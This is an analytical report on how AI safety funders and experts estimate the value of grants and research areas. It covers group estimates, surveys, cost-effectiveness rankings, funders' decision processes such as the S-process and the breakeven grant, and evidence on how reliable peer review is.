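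After seeing both sets of results, the participants gave a single best guess for each grant. Many assigned most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others. One researcher gave 71% of the total to GovAI and 21% to scholarships for two students, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, which makes GovAI's grant 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships. But GovAI's grant was also larger, at $429,770, while the scholarships were apparently the ones that Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships* lists at about $159,000. This researcher's guess therefore makes GovAI only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar.

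About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and each participant divided roughly 100 units of value among them. One person missed the discussion and read the notes. This time the estimates were mostly in agreement, by which Sempere meant that the participants' intervals overlapped. For GovAI they were:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233 (an 80% interval)
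- 20 to 180

All six ranges include the numbers from 48 to 54. But the first is so wide that it would overlap with almost anything. The second puts the grant's value at nearly half the total or more, while the third includes the possibility that the grant did harm. A donor could not treat this overlap as a shared estimate of the grant's value.

Sempere estimated that the exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time, and thought practice might reduce this to one hour. He estimated that the effective altruism movement makes 300 to 1,000 grants a year. Even without the improvement, evaluating all of them would take the equivalent of half to two full-time people. That would cost little compared with the grants themselves, since the nine in the exercise alone came to about $4.1 million. But he recommended the method only for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements,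 not for important decisions.

### What agreement shows

The participants may have converged because they learned the same facts from one another. They may also have yielded to social pressure, or deferred to whoever seemed to know most about each grant, which would improve the estimates only if that person was in fact well informed. Sempere considers convergence a weak sign of accuracy. He cites a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Continued disagreement would therefore have meant that something was wrong, but the participants could still have agreed on a wrong answer.

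How much a group improves on one person depends on how similar their errors are. If ρ is the correlation between any two participants' errors, the typical error of the average of six estimates, compared with the error of one, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/6).

If six people's errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically 41% as far off as one person's estimate. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 76% as far off, and at 0.9 it is 96% as far off, so averaging in the other five estimates barely reduces the error. Sempere's participants came from his own circle, and he had given them a briefing that included some of his opinions about the grants. Both probably raised the correlation before the discussion, which may have raised it further.

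It is also hard to tell how much the hour of discussion changed anyone's views, because the results from before it were accidentally means and the results from after it were medians. The mean and median of a lopsided distribution can differ greatly, so the numbers could change even if the person's opinion did not. Sempere suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently, to see whether they reach similar numbers without hearing the first group's arguments.

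### Grants that may have done harm

Sempere had planned to combine estimates with a geometric mean and had not considered that some would be negative, which "wrought havoc" on his results. If one researcher values a grant at −2 and another at 8, the geometric mean is the square root of −16, which is not a real number. If they value it at −2 and −8, the geometric mean is 4, a positive value for a grant that both think did harm.

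Ratios have the same problem. If B did harm, a project rated "three times as valuable as B" is worse than B, because it did three times as much harm. This matters in AI safety because informed people disagree about whether RLHF, or tighter regulation, raises or lowers the risk.

An ordinary average can include negative numbers, but the participants who use the largest numbers dominate it. In Sempere's earlier trial, one participant's values spanned about five orders of magnitude and another's almost 13. In the final round, everyone divided the same 100 units, which avoids most of this problem because a participant who gives one grant more has to give the others less. Participants can also give a harmful grant a negative share.

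### A survey of 105 research areas

Comparing every pair of 105 research areas would take 5,460 answers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted to rank that many, so it asked for ratings. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), on two claims:

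- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table shows the top six areas and two others, with the number of ratings in brackets.

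| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
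| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that protects a model while it runs) | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to third place. The sixth-ranked area's score is much more reliable, because it has 16 ratings and the smallest spread among the areas the report singles out for agreement. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because each had fewer than three ratings on one of the questions.

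An average rating can also hide disagreement among experts. Seven respondents gave feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, an average importance rating of 3.43, with a variance of 2.95. Two 5s, three 4s and two 1s would give these figures. A donor who saw only the average might think the experts were lukewarm, when most of them could have been enthusiastic and the rest strongly opposed. The respondents rated research that tests and applies interpretability methods as more promising than feature and circuit analysis, at 17.5 compared with 10.9.

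The report's summary says eight areas are highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, though its table lists nine. Six of the nine concern security, including access control, confidential computing and preventing a model from copying itself to another computer. The other three are methods for supervising or understanding advanced models. One of these, understanding how language models reason, is also listed among the 15 most promising areas, although its tractability rating of 3.5 is below the report's minimum of 4 for that list.

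IAPS's summary, *Expert Survey*, reports that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, and treats this as a sign of broad optimism. But the respondents were rating fields they had chosen to work in, and people rarely work for years on something they consider unimportant or hopeless. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own research.

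### Why promise is not value per dollar

A donor who gives $10 million to a research area can estimate the benefit as

fall in risk = fall in risk if the area's problems were solved × share of those problems that $10 million would solve.

The promise score resembles this formula, but the survey did not ask for either quantity. Suppose solving all of one area's problems would lower existential risk by 100 basis points, and $10 million would solve 1% of them, lowering the risk by one basis point. In another area, solving all the problems would lower the risk by only five basis points, but $10 million would solve 40% of them, lowering the risk by two basis points. An expert could strongly agree that solving either area's problems would be significant and give both areas a 5 for importance, even though solving the first area's problems would lower the risk 20 times as much.

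The threshold for harm makes this problem worse for a longtermist, because a research area that would prevent accidents killing 200 people can get the same rating as one that would prevent human extinction.

The scale also limits how far apart two areas can score. The highest promise score in the survey is 4.6 times the lowest. Among Sempere's nine grants, the researcher who favoured GovAI valued it at about 64 times the average of the bottom seven. A pair of five-point scales could not express that gap, because the largest possible ratio is 25.

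Multiplying ratings also assumes that the numbers measure equal steps, and the ranking can depend on this. An area rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, just behind the 16 of an area rated 4 for both. But if a 5 for importance means ten times as important as a 4, the first area should be far ahead. The respondents' answers don't show which interpretation is right.

A low tractability score doesn't mean poor value for a larger donor either. If securing model weights would cost $200 million and lower the risk by 40 basis points, each basis point would cost $5 million. Spending only $10 million might still achieve almost nothing, so an expert would be right to give it a tractability score of 1. Coefficient Giving could fund such a programme from its planned 2026 budget, and for a donor of that size, the areas with high importance and low tractability may be the best to investigate.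 O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend larger, coordinated programmes for such areas.

The ratings can still help a new donor see which areas informed people take seriously, and they took respondents about ten minutes per field. Rethink Priorities' survey of governance goals served a similar purpose for policy, which IAPS left out.

Surveys can ask for quantities instead. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how likely catastrophic harm would be if organisations carried on as usual, and how likely if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of what those efforts would achieve. Even with such efforts, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities above 10%. But the question covers all the efforts organisations might make together, so a donor would need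 a separate version for each research area and budget.

### A ranking of AI security priorities

In July 2026 the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND published a ranking that includes cost-effectiveness. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did not ask anyone how cost-effective a project was. They calculated it from three inputs:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

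Five interviews produced an initial list of 60 projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, fourteen experts, half from industry and the rest from government and civil society, rated the projects' importance. Seven others rated the effort each would take, including money, coordination and organisational difficulty. Researchers then counted the existing efforts on each project. Dividing by that count plus one gives a new effort an equal share of the credit, which is its average value rather than its marginal value.

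Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which they thought was closer to the wording of the workshop's scoring guide. On this scale, a project rated 1 counts as harmful, and a 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, importance divided by cost-effectiveness, is roughly the effort multiplied by the number of teams that would share the credit.

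| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 | About 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 | About 2,000 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Standards for expert red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.0 | 1.27 | 14 |
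| Public hub of security guides and tools | 8.8 | 2.29 | 4 |

The two rankings have little in common. The hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, although the workshop considered the deterrence strategy more than five times as important. By the published scores, only the auditing protocols are in the top ten for both. They rank second for cost-effectiveness, but the final list of cost-effective priorities omits them because the report lists them only under importance to avoid duplicates.

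Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundations the field still lacks, such as shared resources and incident response. The most important projects tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult technical research. In the table, importance varies about fivefold, while the divisor, which is based on estimates of effort and existing work, varies about 500-fold and so largely determines the cost-effectiveness scores.

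Small changes in the workshop ratings could also have reordered the importance list. When 14 people rate a project, one person switching from a 4 to a 5 adds 6.4 points. The tenth project was 11.7 points behind the first, so two such switches could have moved it to the top.

IAPS's respondents and the security panels both considered confidential computing very important and hard to achieve. But its promise in the IAPS survey is 74% of the top score, while its cost-effectiveness in the security ranking is about a hundredth of the top score. It looks like a slightly weaker option in the first and a terrible one in the second, mostly because the two reports turned opinions into numbers differently. A donor can use the shared judgement, but neither figure is a good guide to how much to give.

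Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of the report's authors co-founded it and hold equity in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, which several of the recommendations would favour. The report discloses all this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses.

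The experts' ratings limited how much the authors could influence the importance scores. The authors' organisations had more discretion over the count of existing efforts, since their researchers decided which ones were large and specific enough to include. If they missed the only existing effort on a project, correcting the count from zero to one would halve the project's estimated cost-effectiveness.

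## How funders decide without an estimate

Experts can rate a whole research area, but a funder has to decide whether to give a particular team a particular sum. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, usually makes that decision without calculating how much a grant would lower existential risk. Some smaller funders turn opinions into scores or rankings and use them to divide their money.

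### From a lead to a grant

80,000 Hours describes in detail how AI safety grantmakers work, drawing largely on current and former staff of Coefficient. The writer of the account also used to work at Coefficient, which funds 80,000 Hours, so the account is well informed but not independent. It is also meant to attract people to grantmaking.

A grantmaker first has to find something to fund. Some leads come from conferences, or from reading new research and asking the researchers what they would do with a million dollars. Others come from requests for proposals, and a single request can bring in 500 projects. Sometimes the grantmaker supplies the idea. While at Coefficient, Julian Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record of preparing people for AI safety work. He suggested that IAPS, the think tank behind the survey of 105 research areas, start one for practical policy skills. IAPS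 had considered this before, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

Coefficient has since put more effort into this kind of work. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient had received no good applications for many gaps in the field, so its staff closed a request for proposals to free up time for strategy and headhunting. A ranking of existing charities would not have helped with this, because it leaves out projects that have not started. The fellowship at IAPS, for example, did not exist until someone proposed it.

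The grantmaker then has to judge how much good the project would do if it went well, and how likely its team is to make that happen. For the first question, grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. For smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference, they use back-of-the-envelope calculations, which multiply a few rough inputs. If a $100,000 conference will attract 100 people instead of the 200 its organisers expect, the cost per participant rises from $500 to $1,000, but the grantmaker still has to judge whether one person's attendance is worth that much.

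The second question is about people. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts. 80,000 Hours describes a composite of several real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their new team. Nobody has data on how much this history should lower the project's chance of success. For policy work, appearance and manner matter too, and the 80,000 Hours writer often heard grantmakers doubt that someone would "come across well on Capitol Hill".

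A grantmaker who is unsure about a project can attach conditions instead of refusing. Suppose a team asks for $400,000 and has a 40% chance of succeeding, and it will be clear after the first $150,000 whether the project is working. If the funder pays the remaining $250,000 only if the project is working, the expected cost is $150,000 + 0.4 × $250,000, or $250,000. Each success then costs $625,000 on average instead of $1 million, an improvement the grantmaker can recognize without knowing what a success is worth.

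Finally, the grantmaker writes up the case for whoever approves the grant, stating which points the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is. The approver is usually a senior colleague, but some funders approve grants themselves. These funders tend to know less about the field and to care more about whether a project excites them. They can also rule out whole areas. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, did this when it stopped funding some of Coefficient's smaller causes.

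One reason funders decide without an estimate is speed. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start a new organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower. If Coefficient had spent a month on a better estimate, the researchers might have taken other jobs.

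### What Coefficient calculates

Coefficient Giving does have a numerical standard for its grants in global health and wellbeing. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines a unit of value as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life is worth about 100,000 units. Coefficient aims for at least 2,000 units per dollar spent (a "2,000x" return), or a year of healthy life for every $50.

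One of its examples is a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner does good only if official bodies confirm that it is accurate and regulators in countries where lead paint is a serious danger use it and then reduce the lead in paint. Coefficient's staff estimated the probability of each step under several scenarios. Their best guesses implied that the project would reduce the world's total burden of lead by 0.16%, which is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, a return of roughly 6,500x.

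Sempere used the same method for GovAI, and the probabilities are guesses in both cases. But Coefficient could multiply its 0.16% by an existing estimate of how much harm lead does, while Sempere also had to guess the size of the risk.

80,000 Hours notes that the 2,000x target does not apply to AI safety grants, but adds that Coefficient presumably doesn't consider these grants much less valuable, since it would not otherwise make them. This is a reasonable inference about what Coefficient's staff believe, but it is not evidence that the grants meet the target.

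Applied to AI safety, the target of $50 per healthy year would let Coefficient pay up to $1.6 billion for a one-basis-point reduction in risk. That reduction would avert 800,000 expected deaths, which saves 32 million healthy years at 40 years per death. Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point is 16 times as strict, even though the $1.6 billion ignores future generations.

Coefficient has made one numerical claim about its AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that it can typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives four reasons but no calculation:

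- Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities, for example certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.
- Policy groups benefit from donors who fit their politics or their country, and many of Coefficient's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots. It was slow to increase its funding for technical safety, for example, and was glad that a smaller fund had been supporting such work independently.
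- AI safety receives too little money. Philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

The shortage of money makes both an outside donor's dollar and Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable, so it can't explain why the outside donor's is worth more. Coefficient's blind spots are a good reason to have other funders, but it can't recommend a project it has overlooked. The outside dollar's extra value therefore has to come mainly from projects that Good Ventures won't fund or can't fund alone.

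Suppose a group wants at most half its money from Good Ventures. Each dollar from someone else then allows Good Ventures to add another, which Coefficient calls an implicit match. If a dollar to this group does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the two dollars are worth 2v. But Good Ventures' dollar would have been worth 1 elsewhere, so the outside donor's contribution is

2v − 1.

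This equals 2 when v is 1.5, and 5 when v is 3. When v is 1, it equals 1, so the match adds nothing. To justify the claim through matching alone, Coefficient would have to know of groups that are 1.5 to 3 times as good as its marginal grant but short of outside donors. That is plausible, since Coefficient sees more proposals than anyone else. But donors can't check this, and Coefficient made the claim in an article inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to seek its advice.

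### The breakeven grant

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced they were closing it. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the grants totaled just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. In early 2023 the fund received around 90 applications a month, so its managers could not spend long on most of them.

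*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how the fund decided which grants to make. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed a project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to 5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold, which rose from 2.0–2.5 in earlier years to 2.9 in 2023. A project with scores of 4, 2.5 and 1.8 would average about 2.8, enough for a grant in earlier years but not in 2023.

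The managers had raised the threshold because there was less money for longtermist projects after the end of 2022. By their own scores, the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. The fund might therefore have rejected a project in 2023 that was as good as one it had funded a year earlier.

The scores rarely came from explicit calculations. One manager guessed that the fund's managers made a back-of-the-envelope calculation for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made calculations for whole classes of grants, such as independent research or websites, and then used rough rules for individual applications.

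A third manager mostly compared each application with a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making. If the new grant costs X times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asks which of these would be better:

C grants like the new one, or X × C breakeven grants.

C can be any number that makes both sides of the comparison whole numbers. Suppose the breakeven grant costs $40,000 and the new one $100,000, so X is 2.5. With C set to 2, the manager compares two grants like the new one with five breakeven grants, which cost $200,000 either way. If a breakeven grant has a 20% chance of starting someone's career in AI safety, five of them start one career on average. The manager then judges whether two grants like the new one would do more good than that.

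Comparing an application with a breakeven grant gives its relative value and takes the cost into account, which a manager might neglect when scoring a project that sounds impressive. But the result depends on which grant the manager treats as breakeven. Two managers who judge the same application equally well can still disagree about funding it because they remember different examples. The comparison also cannot show that the breakeven grant was worth making.

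### The S-process

Averaging scores lets the LTFF's more sceptical managers outvote an enthusiastic one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a different procedure, called the S-process. According to *Closing the LTFF*, funders have used it to distribute over $100 million.

Several recommenders study the applications, and each draws a marginal value curve for every organisation, showing how valuable the next dollar would be once it has received a given amount. Most curves fall, because organisations spend their first money on what they need most. The recommenders discuss their views and revise their curves. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money they would like each one to direct. A computer program then allocates the budget in small steps, and the funder can adjust the result.

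The invented example below has two recommenders, Ann and Ben, and three organisations. The numbers are the values each recommender puts on successive $100,000 instalments.

| Recommender and organisation | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann on X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ann on Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann on Z | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben on X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on Y | 9 | 8 | 2 |
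| Ben on Z | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A funder with $400,000 trusts Ann and Ben equally, so they take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. Ann starts with X and Ben with Y. On her second turn, Ann chooses Z's first instalment, which she scores at 7, over X's second, which she scores at 6. Ben then chooses Y's second instalment, which he scores at 8, over Z's second, which he scores at 4. X and Z each receive $100,000, and Y receives $200,000. If the funder trusted Ann with three quarters of the money, she would have three turns and Ben one, and $100,000 would move from Y to X.

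Only the relative sizes of Ann's numbers matter, so multiplying all of them by ten would not change how much each organisation receives. Unlike the participants in Sempere's early trial, she would gain no influence by using larger numbers.

The S-process also favours projects with one strong supporter. If the funder had only $200,000, X and Y would receive all of it, though Ann sees little value in Y and Ben sees little in X. A committee that averaged their values would fund Z first, because its average is 7, compared with 5.5 for X and 5 for Y. The S-process is more likely than such a committee to fund a project whose value only one expert has recognised, but also more likely to fund one that a single expert has overrated. In this simple version, Ben couldn't stop Ann from funding X even if he was sure it would do harm.

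Lightcone Commons, a new platform for several funders, uses a version of this process. Evaluators rank the projects by priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. A ranking takes less work than a set of curves, but it doesn't show how much better the first project is than the second.

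With regranting, which Manifund offers, a donor gives a budget to one person, who decides alone how to spend it. Decisions can be quick because nobody has to combine opinions, but a bad grant can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

### Reviewing a funder instead of a grant

Most donors cannot use any of these procedures, so they have to choose whose judgement to trust. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, reviews funders to help donors choose. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, assessed Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund and tried to compare it with the LTFF.

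Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed that year, including planning and correspondence. It also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had started the Longview fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written the fund's public reports, which it handed over to Longview partway through the review.

Longview gave Townsend at least partial access to its reasoning on six past grants or investigations, and showed him its questionnaires for applicants and its private list of advisers. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified outsiders and another funder, which had suggested the project. Townsend could follow the argument and found no important gaps, but he did not know the field, so he had to trust Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. A reviewer in this position can check whether a funder considers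 the right questions much better than whether its answers are right.

Longview had no clear measure of how beneficial each grant was and no defined funding bar. It roughly ranked its options and funded the best ones. Longview said that a formal measure would take a lot of work to create and update, and that it made few enough grants to compare them directly. Townsend came to think this might be right. In 2025 Longview said in Trazzi's thread that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates. Its methods may have changed, but a funder can also use estimates to rank projects without setting a fixed bar.

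Townsend thought Longview's procedures needed less improvement than the LTFF's, but he did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. He found no clear, justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar. Giving What We Can therefore recommended both and decided to split the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. The payments listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* from October 2024 to June 2026 follow this split and include $619,455.74 for each.

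An equal split is sensible when nobody can tell which option is better, but it can still sacrifice a lot of good. If one fund did twice as much good per dollar as the other, the split would achieve only 75% of what the better fund would have achieved with all the money. Finding out which fund was better would then be worth as much as raising a third more in donations, or over $400,000 on these payments. That would justify far more than ten days of research, if more research could settle the question.

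### How judgement passes from one funder to the next

A donor to the Risks and Resilience Fund relied on Giving What We Can, which relied on Longview and the LTFF. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* explains that Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund would in turn sometimes judge an organisation from other funders' evaluations. A project with three funders may therefore have had only one thorough investigation, and a donor who treats their support as three independent opinions will be too confident in the project.

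Recommendations can become circular. Longview Philanthropy has decided to close its Emerging Challenges Fund because it thinks it is better suited to advising major donors. It directs donors who want to keep supporting such work to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it says it has not evaluated in depth. Longview also mentions that the Risks and Resilience Fund has previously allocated money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

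A good reputation is also hard to transfer to new people. The LTFF's managers closed it rather than pass its name to a new team, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Its managers had made grants on the side while spending most of their time on work like that of its grantees. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team. Up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money will go to projects its old managers choose, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest will help start the new fund.

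As a result, both funds Giving What We Can relied on in this area are closing. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that donations it received before October 2026 will go to the two funds' final rounds. Giving What We Can approached eight other possible evaluators this year, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for a review, with results due by December. It plans to review the Transformative AI Fund and others in early 2027, and will probably hold some donations until then. Its previous round of reviews, described in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, took about 20 researcher-days per organisation but covered only global health.

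### What a rejection tells other donors

A donor who doesn't want to rely on a fund can try to compare organisations directly. *GiveWell for AI safety*, the 20-hour attempt for Manifund, first divides the field by what organisations are trying to do. Some develop checks to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models, while others try to make the models themselves safe. The author then used information that any donor could find online to look for non-profits working to make superintelligent systems safe, and found 13. Six were openly seeking donations. They ranged from the Center for AI Safety to groups with fewer than ten staff, and the author was unsure how to rank them.

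A major obstacle was the worry that other funders had already rejected these groups for good reasons, a problem known as adverse selection. If half of all projects are good, and a large funder supports 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, then only 20% of the projects it rejects are good. A donor who chose at random from the rejected projects would pick a good one 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a donor who chose at random from all projects.

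But a project may lack funding because the large funder never considered it. If half of all projects never reached the funder, 40% of those without its support are good. Coefficient's staff say that a lack of grantmakers limits how much they can give, and Good Ventures rules out some projects for reasons other than quality. Other donors would benefit greatly from knowing whether an unfunded project was rejected on its merits, fell outside a funder's scope or was never reviewed, but funders seldom publish this. For example, Open Philanthropy supported Timaeus, a research group on the Manifund post's list, several months after Manifund gave it a start-up grant. The post's author could see this, but could not tell why Open Philanthropy had not supported the others on the list, or whether they had applied.

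### The dispute over written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He has criticised AI governance funders for having no written criteria for most of their grants. After Open Philanthropy refused to fund the group, he said he did not know "what criteria or measurement system they're using". If applicants don't know what a funder is looking for, they can't tell whether to change their plans or apply elsewhere. A funder without written criteria may also judge similar applications differently without noticing.

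Funders write down some of what they consider. The Manifund post lists Open Philanthropy and Longview among those that have published criteria, though not assessments of individual organisations. Longview's internal template includes questions about whether someone else would pay for the project, how it is meant to reduce risk, what experts think of it, and what the case against it is. These questions don't determine how much weight each answer should have. Townsend found that Longview did not always cover every question. One investigation, for example, included very little about how large the grant should be.

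Longview answered this kind of criticism in its reply to Townsend, saying that a formal measure takes time away from finding and assessing grants. Coefficient Giving says that numerical models can overvalue what is easy to measure and undervalue basic research or policy change. Published criteria could also distort applications. According to 80,000 Hours, some applicants already go to great lengths to follow a grantmaker's passing suggestions, and they would have even more reason to describe their work in terms of an official scoring system.

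These are good arguments against a fixed formula, but weaker ones against telling applicants why they were rejected. A fund that received 90 applications a month and spent 20 minutes explaining each decision would need 30 hours a month, less than a fifth of one full-time job. The explanations would also give applicants something to show other donors. But when the main reason for a rejection is doubt about a person, a short explanation may be hard to write, and the applicant may not want to show it to other donors.

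Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to publishing reasons. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants. One of its managers suspected that some people early in their careers did not want a public link to effective altruism or longtermism. Only a small minority asked for privacy because their work involved dangerous information. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, this lets it support confidential and riskier projects.

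Funders' public reports can be one-sided. Townsend compared the Emerging Challenges Fund's public reports with Longview's internal notes and found that the reports explained why Longview liked each project but left out possible downsides, which the notes almost always discussed. He mostly blamed Giving What We Can, which had written the reports.

The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026. The reports are meant to give totals by cause and grant size, and to explain why the fund made some of its grants. The fund has not promised to explain its rejections, so other donors may still have to ask the applicants about them.

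## How reliable expert judgement is, and whether rough numbers improve it

Funders who choose AI safety grants by judgement assume that experts can tell good projects from bad ones in advance. Most of the evidence on this comes from medical research grants and AI conferences, where several people judge the same work and researchers can later measure the results.

### Whether reviewers agree

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS tested how consistently reviewers judge AI research. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%.

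Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, these disagreements meant that repeating the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The reviews still carried information, since a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee had rejected. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave nearly the same result. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another AI conference, reproduces the 23% in a simulation with three reviewers per paper.

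The committees did worst at picking the best work. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. This is discouraging for a donor who hopes to find the few exceptional projects, though the organisers also considered how interesting a paper would be to a broad audience.

Unlike conference reviewers, who judge finished papers, grantmakers have only a plan to judge. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers rate 25 real applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but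 different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. In a presentation of results from the same project, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the reviewers met in panels, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Sempere's six researchers also agreed more after an hour's discussion, but a second group might have agreed on quite different values.

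Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that Pier and colleagues used only applications that the NIH had funded. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance of reviewers' errors)

Suppose the reviewers' errors have a variance of 1. If they see proposals ranging from hopeless to excellent, whose quality has a variance of 1.5, reliability is 0.6. If they see only excellent proposals, whose quality has a variance of 0.1, reliability falls to 0.09, even though they are judging just as well. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in two sets of applications that covered the full range of quality, one of them a sample of 2,076 NIH applications.

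Reviewers therefore seem to be much better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found the same pattern using a hypothetical funding threshold. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and more expertise didn't help.

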